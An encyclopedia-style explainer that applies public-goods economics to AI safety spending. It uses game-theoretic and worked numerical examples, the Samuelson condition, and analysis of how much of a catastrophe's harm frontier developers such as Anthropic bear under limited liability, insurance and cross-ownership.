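# AI safety as a public good and free riding among frontier developers

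## What does it mean to call AI safety a public good?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals that nobody intended. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its provider cannot withhold from anyone. National defence is the usual example. Researchers have applied the idea to AI safety because a catastrophe caused by one company's system would also harm its competitors and people who had never used the system. The company's spending on prevention therefore protects others who have not paid for it, which gives the company less reason to spend.

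Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No official list exists, but in late 2026 most people in the field would name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Some would also count several Chinese companies whose models are close behind, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) contrasts the developers' public promises to benefit humanity with their incentive, as private companies, to take market share from one another.

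### Public goods, externalities and free riding

Suppose two neighbours, Bob and Sally, share a courtyard full of litter. Clearing it costs 150, and a clean courtyard is worth 100 to each of them. (The figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, which applies them to a radio station.) The clean courtyard is a public good for them because it is non-rival (Bob's enjoyment takes nothing from Sally's) and non-excludable (Bob has no practical way to keep Sally from enjoying it). The job is worth doing, since together they would get 200 for 150. If they split the bill evenly, each ends up 25 better off. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, neither gains or loses anything.

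If Sally pays, Bob gets 100 by keeping his money and 25 by sharing the cost. If she doesn't, he gets zero by keeping his money and loses 50 by paying. Either way, he does better by not paying. Sally faces the same payoffs, so neither pays and the litter stays. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices at which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Yet both neighbours would prefer to have split the bill. Economists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

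Free riding means contributing less to a shared good because others' contributions benefit you anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases in which some people contribute and others free ride from cases in which the temptation to free ride prevents the good from being provided at all. The courtyard is the second kind of case, so nobody there actually free rides. That outcome depends on the numbers. If a clean courtyard were worth 160 to Bob, he would pay the whole 150 himself rather than live with the litter, and Sally would free ride.

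An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person who made it. When Sally drops a wrapper, Bob bears part of the cost, and when Bob picks it up, Sally gets part of the benefit. Public goods always create externalities, but so do many other things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that enables people to make non-consensual intimate images. The victims bear psychological and social costs that are not included in the cost of developing the product. This is a serious market failure, but preventing it protects particular people, whereas preventing a catastrophe would protect everybody at once.

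### The good that everyone shares

In the case of AI, the public good is the absence of a catastrophe, which fits the definition about as well as anything does. One person's safety from a worldwide disaster doesn't reduce anyone else's, and no developer could protect only its own customers from one. Everyone also lives with the same level of risk, whether they would accept more danger in return for faster progress or would accept none.

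A developer cannot manufacture this good outright; it can only change the odds. The economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh set out the relation in a lecture published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Write A for the stock of potentially dangerous capability, D for the stock of defensive capacity, and p(A, D) for the probability of extinction, which rises with A and falls with D. A little more effort M at reducing the risk then changes the probability by

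dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M).

Effort can hold back A or build up D, so both terms are negative. Everyone benefits from the lower p, but only whoever made the effort bears the cost. Leigh had extinction in mind, and much of his argument concerns governments, but a developer facing a smaller catastrophe can likewise slow its own advance or make what it builds safer.

### Five things developers do in the name of safety

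Developers do a lot of work labeled as safety that adds little or nothing to this shared good. Classifying that work requires two more terms. A private good, such as a meal, is something its owner uses up and can keep from others. A club good, such as a film in a cinema, can serve many people at once, but only those the provider admits.

| What the developer does | Who benefits | Type of good |
|---|---|---|
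| Publishes safety research | Anyone able to use it | Public once published, excludable before |
| Makes its own model less likely to cause a catastrophe | Everyone | Public |
| Slows down | Everyone; rivals also gain ground | Public, combined with a private loss |
| Protects the reputation of the AI industry | AI companies | Club |
| Makes its product reliable | Paying customers | Private |

Published safety research easily fits the definition of a public good. If a developer publishes a method for finding hidden faults in a model, every rival can use it without making it less effective. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from the University of Oxford and partner institutions, that the knowledge produced by safety research often qualifies, but the computing power, money and specialist staff it requires are rivalrous and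 excludable. A developer can also keep its results to itself for a while, though Blomquist and colleagues expect most findings to spread because the field is used to open preprints and open-source code. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds the standard reason to expect too little of this work: primary research requires a fixed upfront investment, but much of the return goes to others. Even when research is published, it reduces the risk from a rival's model only if the rival uses it.

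When a developer tests its model for dangerous abilities, guards it against theft, or holds it back until engineers have fixed a fault, competitors and the public are safer even if they adopt nothing and never hear of the work. They benefit even though the work concerns one company's product and nobody else can copy the result as they could copy a paper. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that safety failures can hurt people who never use the product. In this case, the product's users are a small part of those at risk.

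Slowing AI development is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can contribute to a public good by giving up resources or by holding back from something harmful, as when a factory limits its pollution. A developer that slows down contributes in the second way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that face a risk of disaster whenever the most advanced AI is further along than safety. The risk never falls as the gap widens, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If either firm slows down, safety has time to catch up, and both firms benefit.

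A developer that slows down supplies a public good but may lose its lead, which is a rivalrous good because only one developer can be first. After an open letter in March 2023 asked developers to pause for at least six months, *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, by the philosopher Tim Juvshik, argued both that companies that kept going could get ahead and that they would free ride on the safer development that followed. The article treated these two reasons not to pause as one, but they are distinct. A developer with no interest in winning could still leave caution to others, and one that would suffer all the harm from a catastrophe might still hurry if the prize were large enough.

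*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes safety work from speed. In its model, each developer gains by arriving earlier and bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. The paper uses the term "hazard externality" only for the second of these effects. The distinction matters for policy because a rule can address safety work without limiting speed. For example, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading American AI companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

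An industry's reputation benefits fewer people. If an accident turned customers against AI, or led legislators to impose strict rules on every developer, careful and careless companies would both suffer. A shopkeeper would lose nothing, which is why reputation counts as a club good. But unlike a cinema, which can turn away people without tickets, AI companies cannot deny a careless member the benefit of the industry's good name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a closer match in the economist Mancur Olson's example of a parade, which people in tall buildings along the route can watch for free while those in the stands must buy a seat. Companies in the industry can free ride on its reputation even though outsiders have no share in it.

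A developer can charge for reliability and can cut off anyone who does not pay. A business that buys an AI service wants it to follow instructions and not embarrass the business in front of customers, and it will pay more for a service that does. Markets may still supply the wrong amount of reliability, for reasons unconnected with catastrophe. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company behind the model may invest too little, because the product firms do not fully compensate it for the value its safety work creates. The public-good argument therefore does not imply that developers neglect every kind of safety. Where a fault loses them customers,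 they have a commercial reason to fix it, and the same fix sometimes lowers the risk of catastrophe as well.

"AI safety" as a whole is therefore a mixture. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, disagree. They call the safety of AI systems a public good without qualification, because nobody has to pay to benefit from a system's safe operation and any number of people can benefit. This is right about bystanders, but their definition of a safe system includes being steerable, which first benefits the system's users, whom the developer can charge. They also argue that developers will free ride on one another's safety data, such as the expensive records of human preferences used to train models to be less harmful. Part of their case is that careful developers fall behind careless ones, but they concede that this depends on how customers react to unsafe products,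 which implies that developers can sell at least some safety.

A pure public good must be equally available to every member of the community, at no extra cost for each person added. Most things don't meet this definition, which Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls "highly restrictive". The absence of a catastrophe comes close to meeting it, but a developer's safety budget does not.

### Where the idea came from

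By 1740 David Hume had described the free-rider problem, writing that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, because each will try to leave the burden to the rest. Paul Samuelson started the modern theory in 1954 by defining goods that all enjoy in common, and Richard Musgrave added the test of excludability in 1959. Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) examined why small groups supply such goods more easily than large ones. AI entered the discussion through work on the largest-scale disasters, when Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed badly programmed superintelligence among the dangers to humankind as a whole. By 2023 writers were applying the term "public good" to the prevention of such disasters. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which proposed a joint international research project on safety, remarked that "Being a public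 good, AI safety may be underfunded by default". In September 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice and called on the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good, meaning one whose benefits cross every border. Gardels used their phrase as the title of his report on the meeting, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

The label has since been applied to different things. Blomquist and colleagues compared four international statements from 2024 and found that it referred to safety protocols and verification methods in the Venice scientists' statement, scientific knowledge in a declaration signed in Manhattan, and the capacity to govern AI in a Chinese report released in Shanghai. A United Nations advisory body also included infrastructure. Juvshik uses the label more loosely still, calling AI itself a public good and comparing it to a subway. But a subway can exclude people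 who do not pay, and so can a company that sells access to a model.

The Oxford paper mainly adds states to the analysis. Governments can free ride on one another much as companies can, and a government may also fear that while it pays for safety, its competitors will spend their money on offensive AI or economic advantage. But a state may also be like the Bob who values a clean courtyard at 160. Blomquist and colleagues borrow Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members have enough at stake, and enough resources, to supply a public good whatever others do. A great power might enforce safety standards at home purely out of self-interest and protect everyone else in the process. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because powers that act alone can also provoke each other into racing, and the states with the most advanced AI are currently strategic rivals.

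Sharing safety research is also awkward between rivals because some of it makes models more capable, and a government may not want to give a competitor that benefit. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that describing safety as a responsibility of all humanity makes it easier for the few companies and governments building these systems to neglect it.

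## Why do developers acting separately choose less safety than they would choose together?

Bob and Sally could only clear the courtyard or leave it, but a developer chooses how much safety work to do, because it can always test a model for another week or hire another security engineer. It stops too soon for much the same reason that Bob keeps his money. It would pay the full cost of another week of testing but get only part of the benefit.

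### One developer's choice

Suppose that n identical developers each decide, once, how much to spend on precautions, meaning anything costly that lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Developer i spends x_i, and p(x_i) is the probability that it causes a catastrophe anyway. Spending more lowers that probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. If any developer causes a catastrophe, every developer loses L. Adding the developers' probabilities together gives a good enough total when they are small (three independent risks of 3% make 8.7%, against 9% by addition). Developer i therefore wants to minimise

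x_i + L × [p(x_1) + p(x_2) + … + p(x_n)].

It controls only x_i. Another dollar of precaution costs it a dollar and reduces p(x_i) slightly, so it keeps spending until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar of expected loss:

L × [−p′(x_i)] = 1,

where −p′(x_i) is the reduction in probability that one more dollar buys.

This condition includes only the developer's own loss, even though the same dollar also protects the other developers and the public.

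The condition also doesn't include rivals' spending, so developer i's best choice is the same however much the others spend on safety. When every developer makes its best choice, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and no developer can change the others' choices by spending more itself. Strictly speaking, the externality in this model causes the shortfall without any free riding, since no developer spends less because others spend more.

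### Adding up everyone's benefit

When one person eats a meal, the cook need only compare its cost with what it is worth to that person. A public good benefits many people at once, so their benefits have to be added together. The Samuelson condition, named after Paul Samuelson, is that the right amount of a public good is the amount at which

MB_1 + MB_2 + … + MB_N = MC.

MB (marginal benefit) is what one more unit is worth to each person, and MC (marginal cost) is what that unit costs. The courtyard was worth clearing because Bob and Sally each valued it at 100, and their total of 200 exceeded the cost of 150. Samuelson's condition is the same test applied to each additional unit.

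*Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) recounts that critics attacked Samuelson's 1954 paper on several grounds, but that public goods now appear in almost every textbook. Samuelson's condition describes what economists call the first best (*Samuelsons rule for public goods*, 2017). It identifies the ideal amount of a public good but doesn't explain how to reach it.

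For precautions, the marginal cost of a dollar is a dollar. Its marginal benefit to any one person is that person's loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the reduction in probability. If V is the sum of all the losses that a decision-maker counts, the rule becomes

V × [−p′(x)] = 1.

A developer deciding alone sets V equal to L. At the industry optimum, which maximises the developers' combined payoff, V is nL. At the social optimum, which counts everybody, V is nL plus the harm to the rest of the world. Because precautions have diminishing returns, a larger V always justifies more of them. Developers acting separately therefore take fewer precautions than would suit them jointly (the industry gap), and even the jointly chosen level would be lower than is best for everyone (the public gap).

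### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. There are three developers, and spending x billion dollars leaves each of them with a catastrophe probability of

p(x) = 0.03 × exp(−x).

With no spending the probability is 3%, and each billion spent removes about 63% of the remaining risk. On this curve −p′(x) equals p(x), so the rule V × p(x) = 1 gives a remaining risk of 1/V, with V in billions. The spending needed to reach it is ln(0.03V) billion.

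A catastrophe would cost each developer $1,000 billion and would cost everyone together, developers included, $100,000 billion.

| Whose losses count | V ($ billion) | Spending by each developer ($ billion) | Risk from each developer | Risk from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's | 1,000 | 3.4 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| All three developers' | 3,000 | 4.5 | 0.033% | 0.1% |
| Everyone's | 100,000 | 8.0 | 0.001% | 0.003% |

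For example, a developer that has spent $3 billion on safety could spend another $1 billion to lower its probability of causing a catastrophe from 0.149% to 0.055%. That reduction would be worth $0.94 billion to the developer, slightly less than it costs, but $2.8 billion to the three developers together and $94 billion to the world. The developer stops at a total of $3.4 billion because each dollar beyond that would lower its own expected loss by less than a dollar. A company with less than about $33 billion to lose would spend nothing.

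The developer in this example bears 1% of the total harm. This fraction, its internalised share, determines how far the private choice falls short of the social optimum. Here, each developer leaves 100 times the socially optimal risk. The total size of the catastrophe matters less. If it were ten times worse for everybody, spending in all three rows would rise by $2.3 billion and the gaps between them would stay the same. In practice, a company's own loss has a ceiling that doesn't apply to the public's, so a worse catastrophe would probably reduce the company's share.

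*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a gap that does grow with the damage. In its model, a firm deploys a risky system once the system's value passes a threshold. In the winner-takes-all case, the private threshold is I/π and the social one is (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, where I is the investment, π is the probability that safety research has made deployment safe, and D is the damage if it has not. If I is 10, π is 0.9 and D is 1,000 (again invented), a firm deploys when the system is worth 11, although society would be better off waiting until it was worth 233. D does not appear in the private threshold, so a larger D raises only the social one. This is an extreme case, since the developers in the table have a good deal to lose.

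### Why an agreement among developers is not enough

When the three developers decide separately, each spends $3.4 billion and faces a 0.3% chance of losing $1,000 billion, so its spending and expected loss add up to $6.4 billion. If all three spend $4.5 billion instead, the total falls to $5.5 billion each. All three therefore have a reason to agree to the higher spending, which leaves each $0.9 billion better off. But as in the prisoner's dilemma, each also has a reason to cheat, because a developer that went back to $3.4 billion while the others kept their word would reduce its own total to about $5.1 billion.

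*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly argues that real AI developers are likely to take much less care than would be efficient, because one careless developer could devastate the whole industry and its competitors would bear most of the loss. The paper suggests that a mandate could raise both developers' profits and public welfare by preventing an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of public trust that would follow. It also says that making the industry collectively liable for the losses left over after a catastrophe would make the shared problem more explicit.

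That reasoning holds for the industry gap but not for the public gap, because moving from the agreement to the social optimum would cost the developers money. If each developer spent $8.0 billion, its total cost would also be about $8.0 billion, since hardly any expected loss would remain. That is $2.5 billion more than under the agreement and $1.6 billion more than with no agreement. Three developers negotiating in their own interest would not sign up to it, however much they trusted one another. The people who would benefit from each developer's extra $3.5 billion of precaution are not part of the negotiation.

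The agreement still benefits outsiders a lot. The developers' spending plus the whole world's expected losses total about $310 billion when developers act separately, $113 billion when they act together and $27 billion at the social optimum. The agreement closes less than a quarter of the gap between separate and optimal spending, but it achieves about 70% of the possible saving because the first dollars spent remove the most risk. The remaining risk is still 33 times the optimal level.

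In principle, sharing the cost of safety could close both gaps. If a developer's two rivals each paid a third of its safety costs, the developer would weigh only the remaining third against its own loss and choose to spend 4.5. If the rest of the world paid 99%, the developer would choose 8.0. Economists use the term Lindahl taxes for charges proportional to each person's marginal benefit. Such taxes are hard to set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because nobody can observe how much other people value the good, and anyone who expects to pay accordingly has a reason to understate its value to them. A developer asked how much it stood to lose from a rival's catastrophe would also have a reason to give a low figure.

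For ordinary product faults, an agreement could make safety worse. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk and considers errors such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers unqualified legal advice, which damages only that agency's reputation. In the model, a firm's profit falls when its own costs rise and grows when its rivals' costs rise, and both effects are stronger the more alike their products are. Making a chatbot safer therefore takes business away from rivals, so firms that coordinated to maximise their joint profit would generally spend less on it. For catastrophic risk, they would spend more on safety if they coordinated, because one developer's precautions also protect its rivals.

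### What the simple model leaves out

The direction of the two gaps depends only on the assumptions that precautions have diminishing returns and that harm spreads beyond the developer that caused it. Their size depends on how quickly risk falls as spending rises. Tsoy assumes that accident costs fall as a power of the amount of safety training data, which is a slower decline than the exponential one in the worked example. If catastrophe risk behaved in the same way, and doubling spending halved the risk, the best level of spending would rise with the square root of V. Counting losses 100 times as large would then justify ten times the spending and leave a tenth of the risk, rather than the hundredth that would remain under the exponential curve. Nobody has established which curve, if either, describes precautions against an AI catastrophe.

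Real developers, unlike those in the model, are not identical. If one of the three had $10,000 billion at stake while the other two still had $1,000 billion each, it would spend $5.7 billion and reduce the risk from its own systems to 0.01%. The total risk would fall only from 0.3% to 0.21%, because this spending would not make the other two developers' systems safer, and they would spend the same as before.

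The model also assumes that developers know the risk. Suppose each believed the initial probability was 0.3% when it was actually 3%. Each would spend $1.1 billion, expecting to reach its preferred risk of 0.1%, but would be left with a risk of 1%. An agreement based on the same mistake would leave each with a risk of 0.33%, which is still higher than well-informed developers would reach without an agreement. Misjudging the danger can therefore do as much harm as ignoring other people's losses, and an agreement does not correct the misjudgment.

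Each developer decides only once, so nobody can respond to what anyone else has done. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead lets two firms change their speed of development at any moment after seeing the other's progress. Firms in that model do not buy safety, which improves at a fixed rate. Even though they count only their own lost profits, they can still hold back when the danger is high enough. A footnote adds that restraint would be easier if firms also counted some of society's losses, which corresponds to raising V.

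In the basic model, precautions cost money but take no time, so a developer gains nothing by being early. The result therefore does not depend on developers rushing to get ahead.

### How much direct evidence there is

The most authoritative statement that AI companies may underinvest in safety comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. In its section on market failures, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the market may not give companies enough reason to reduce AI risks as far as would be best for society. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms fall on third parties. The section describes the public gap but not the industry gap, which exists because a catastrophe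 would also hurt the other developers.

The same section discusses competition. A firm that delays a model for further testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival, and countries may face a similar choice if they believe others are not taking comparable measures. Bengio and colleagues classify this as a market failure too, although it results from competition for a lead and not from either gap.

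For the mismatch in incentives, they cite economic research on the environment, tobacco and the short-termism behind the financial crisis, along with some work on AI regulation. For the effects of competition, they rely mostly on theoretical models of AI races. They also report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long run. Even if every measure worked perfectly, developers could still be taking too few of them.

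The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), said more plainly that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Its case for concern rested on economic theory and on examples from other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where airlines with high fixed costs and thin margins sometimes cut corners on safety procedures. The report added that developers might invest more in safety than the theory predicts, because releasing a risky model could damage a company's reputation and its users' trust, and in the long run this might outweigh the pressure to hurry.

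Better data on spending would help only partly. A developer that spent $8 billion a year on safety could be at the social optimum or far below it, depending on how much risk the next billion would remove. Estimating that requires measuring the remaining risk, but Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

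## How much of the harm from an AI catastrophe falls on the developer that causes it?

In the worked example, each developer bore 1% of the total harm from a catastrophe. A real developer's share depends on what the company is worth, what a court could make it pay, who runs it and, most of all, how bad the disaster is.

If only the company's money counts, the share is

s = min(W, D + B) / H,

where H is the total harm, W is the company's value before the disaster, D is the damages it has to pay, and B is the value it loses in other ways, for instance because customers leave or a regulator restricts its products. The cap W comes from limited liability. Shareholders can lose everything they put into a company, but its creditors generally cannot pursue them for more.

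For a small accident, s can exceed 100%. If a chatbot gives a few people bad advice and thousands of customers cancel, the company may lose more than the victims did, though much of its loss is a gain for its rivals. If anything, such a company has too much reason to be careful. The share falls below 100% when the harm reaches people who cannot make the company pay for it.

### Damages too large to pay

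Lawyers and economists call people judgment-proof if they could not pay in full what a court might order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 liability than a $30,000 one. The same applies to companies. An electric utility with $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

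In Shavell's model, a person must pay for every accident but has assets smaller than the harm. If they are indifferent to risk, they face the same choice as each developer in the worked example, with their assets in place of L. People with very low assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

A negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less than proper care, does better because proper care removes the liability entirely instead of making it a little less likely. On the risk curve from the worked example, a company would take proper care whenever its assets exceeded about 37% of the harm it could cause. A company worth $1.5 trillion would therefore take proper care against disasters of up to about $4 trillion. For larger disasters, it would be cheaper to skimp and risk losing everything. The rule also requires a court to know what proper care is, which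 is hard when engineers disagree. Shavell notes that a careful company may still engage in too much of the dangerous activity, because it doesn't pay for accidents that happen despite its care. For example, a developer might test every model properly but train too many.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. It also describes an opposing effect, in which precautions are slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt, because in bankruptcy the money spent on them would have gone to creditors anyway. This discount depends on how likely bankruptcy is, so it hardly matters for a rare catastrophe.

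Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much a developer could pay the victims of a catastrophe. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion at the end of September. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), it then sold 956 million shares at $83 each and planned to place another $26 billion of stock privately. These sums total roughly $237 billion, before fees and later spending. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. If it went bankrupt, suppliers with claims under those contracts could compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

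A shortage of cash would reduce victims' compensation more than it would weaken the company's incentive to avoid a catastrophe, because shareholders would lose the company's whole value if it collapsed, even if victims received only a small part of it.

In 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examined whether a developer could survive a bill of about $20 billion, the most that commercial insurers seemed able to cover. It found bankruptcy extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but plausible for younger companies such as Anthropic, which was then worth about $60 billion. Anthropic has since grown enough that this finding no longer applies to it. According to the paper, the size of a company's assets probably doesn't explain much of its behaviour. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would probably not act very differently if their companies had to keep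 $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, and other distortions, including the race for market share, are at least as important. That may well be right about a $20 billion accident, but a catastrophe could do a thousand times as much damage.

### Why insurance adds little

Insurance could raise the share of the harm that a developer pays for, because an insurer can pay out more than the developer owns and charges for the risk in advance. If better security lowered the premium, the developer would gain by preventing losses too large for it to cover alone.

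Developers have little reason to buy full liability insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 in assets insured against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, insured parties take efficient care if the insurer can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. If it can't, they may take less care than they would without insurance, because the insurer pays for the harm.

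Governments can require companies to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may keep out some companies with few assets that should be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance can also improve or weaken precautions, depending on what the insurer can observe. This is a serious limitation for AI, because an insurer can easily check whether a building has sprinklers but not whether a model will behave well in untested circumstances.

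A catastrophe is also too large for the insurance market to cover. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The paper puts the surplus capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which is less than Anthropic's market value and has to back every other policy those insurers have sold.

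Anthropic acknowledged that people could sue over harm from its models in the registration statement that American companies must file before selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company also warned in the filing that a catastrophic incident might cause damages too large for it to insure.

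### A moderate disaster and an extreme one

Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, counting only issued shares, or $1.8 trillion including shares that holders of options and convertible notes could still acquire (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). A value of $1.5 trillion lies between these two figures.

Suppose damages and lost business together cost the owners 60 cents for every dollar of harm, until they have nothing left. The 60 cents and the sizes of the disasters below are invented. The last row is based on 8 billion lives at $1 million each, far less than the American government uses when it values a life saved.

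| Total harm | Owners' loss | Internalised share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $60 billion | 60% |
| $2.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 60% |
| $10 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 15% |
| $100 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 1.5% |
| $8,000 trillion (extinction) | $1.5 trillion | 0.02% |

The developer's share of the harm, s, shrinks in larger disasters because the total harm can keep growing after the owners have lost everything they have. On the risk curve from the worked example, a developer leaves the risk at 1/s times the socially optimal level. This is 1.7 times the optimum for the $100 billion disaster, 67 times for the $100 trillion disaster and more than 5,000 times for extinction.

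The estimate for the moderate disaster is weak because it just repeats the assumption about the 60 cents. If victims could not prove who was responsible, or courts found that the company had not been negligent, the owners might lose only 10 cents for each dollar of harm, and the share would be 10%. The estimate for the $100 trillion disaster depends instead on the company's value, because the owners lose everything in either case, and that value is unstable. In the weeks before the listing, investors' estimates of a fair valuation for Anthropic ranged from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion, which would put the share between 1.1% and 2%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth $3.49 trillion in mid-November, so its share would be about 3.5%.

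The cap also affects which precautions a company prefers. An emergency plan that cut the damage from a disaster from $100 trillion to $10 trillion would save the world $90 trillion but save the shareholders nothing. A precaution that prevented the disaster would save the company. Owners who care only about money therefore have some reason to prevent a catastrophe, but no reason to reduce the damage from one that would bankrupt the company anyway.

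Financial markets also discipline a developer less for risking extinction than for risking smaller harms. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Every other investment would perform the same way. An investor has no financial reason to mark down the shares of a company that might end the world, since selling them would not leave the investor better off if it did.

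### Owners with stakes in several developers

An owner with shares in two developers loses on both holdings if an accident at one damages both companies. If the owner holds a fraction a of the developer that causes the accident and b of its rival, and the companies lose L and R, the owner loses aL + bR. A manager of the first developer who served that owner's interests would therefore count the loss as L + (b/a)R instead of L.

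Four large technology companies have interests in more than one developer. Amazon and Google hold the largest outside stakes in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* reports that Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic stock in a private placement, in which Microsoft also took part. Microsoft and Nvidia had already agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). A month later, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* listed both among OpenAI's investors.

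| Company | Interest in Anthropic | Interest in rival AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7%; 23.8% if it converted all its notes | Its own AI models |
| Google | 13.7% | Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion agreed in 2025, plus part of the 2026 placement | OpenAI's main backer |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion agreed in 2025, plus $10 billion in the 2026 placement | Investor in OpenAI |

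These holdings probably change incentives very little. If an accident at Google destroyed Anthropic, Alphabet would bear 13.7% of Anthropic's loss, but that stake is only about 4% of Alphabet's market value. If Anthropic caused the accident, Google's loss would carry even less weight in Anthropic's decisions, because neither Google nor Amazon has voting shares. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The two investors could apply pressure in other ways, since they supply much of Anthropic's computing power and, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), 47% of its 2025 sales went through their cloud services.

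Cross-ownership can even weaken the penalty for carelessness. If customers left OpenAI for Anthropic after an accident, Microsoft and Nvidia would recover part of their loss through their Anthropic shares. An investor who owned every developer outright would still want only the level of safety that is best for the industry, which is lower than the level that is best for the public.

### Would developers be careful because they would die too?

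The people who run AI companies would die in a disaster that killed everyone, and few of them would prosper in one that wrecked the economy. On this view, they already bear much of the risk, so their private decisions should be fairly close to what is best for society.

A chief executive who believed that the next model had a 5% chance of killing everyone would be accepting a 5% chance of his own death, which few people would do for an ordinary profit. This is a good reason to expect some caution. But self-interest accounts only for his own death. If he were entirely selfish, a disaster that killed him and a thousand strangers would be about as bad to him as one that killed all of humanity.

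Including a dollar value for the founders' lives makes little difference to the extinction row of the table. The Paypers puts the combined holding of Anthropic's seven founders at roughly $150 billion, or about $21 billion each. If each founder valued their own life at $100 billion, nearly five times that average, the total loss would rise from $1.5 trillion to $2.2 trillion, and the internalised share from 0.02% to 0.03%.

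A better version of the argument includes the benefits, such as new medicines and higher incomes, which would also go mostly to other people. If a developer received 1% of the gains from releasing a model and bore 1% of the losses, it would release the model in the same cases as society would. This reasoning is somewhat persuasive for decisions about whether to release or delay a model, because delay also deprives the public of benefits. It doesn't work for hiring extra security staff, because the developer pays their entire salaries and gets only 1% of the protection. Even for release decisions, the two shares needn't be equal, because limited liability caps the owners' losses but not their gains.

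Concern for other people could give leaders a much stronger reason to avoid a catastrophe than self-interest does. Suppose a leader gave a dollar of harm to others 1% of the weight of a dollar lost by the company. That would add only about $1 billion to the perceived cost of a $100 billion disaster, but $80 trillion in the extinction row, more than 50 times what the company is worth. No other part of the internalised share keeps growing with the harm, so small differences in how much leaders care about strangers may matter more for extreme risks than large differences in the value of their companies.

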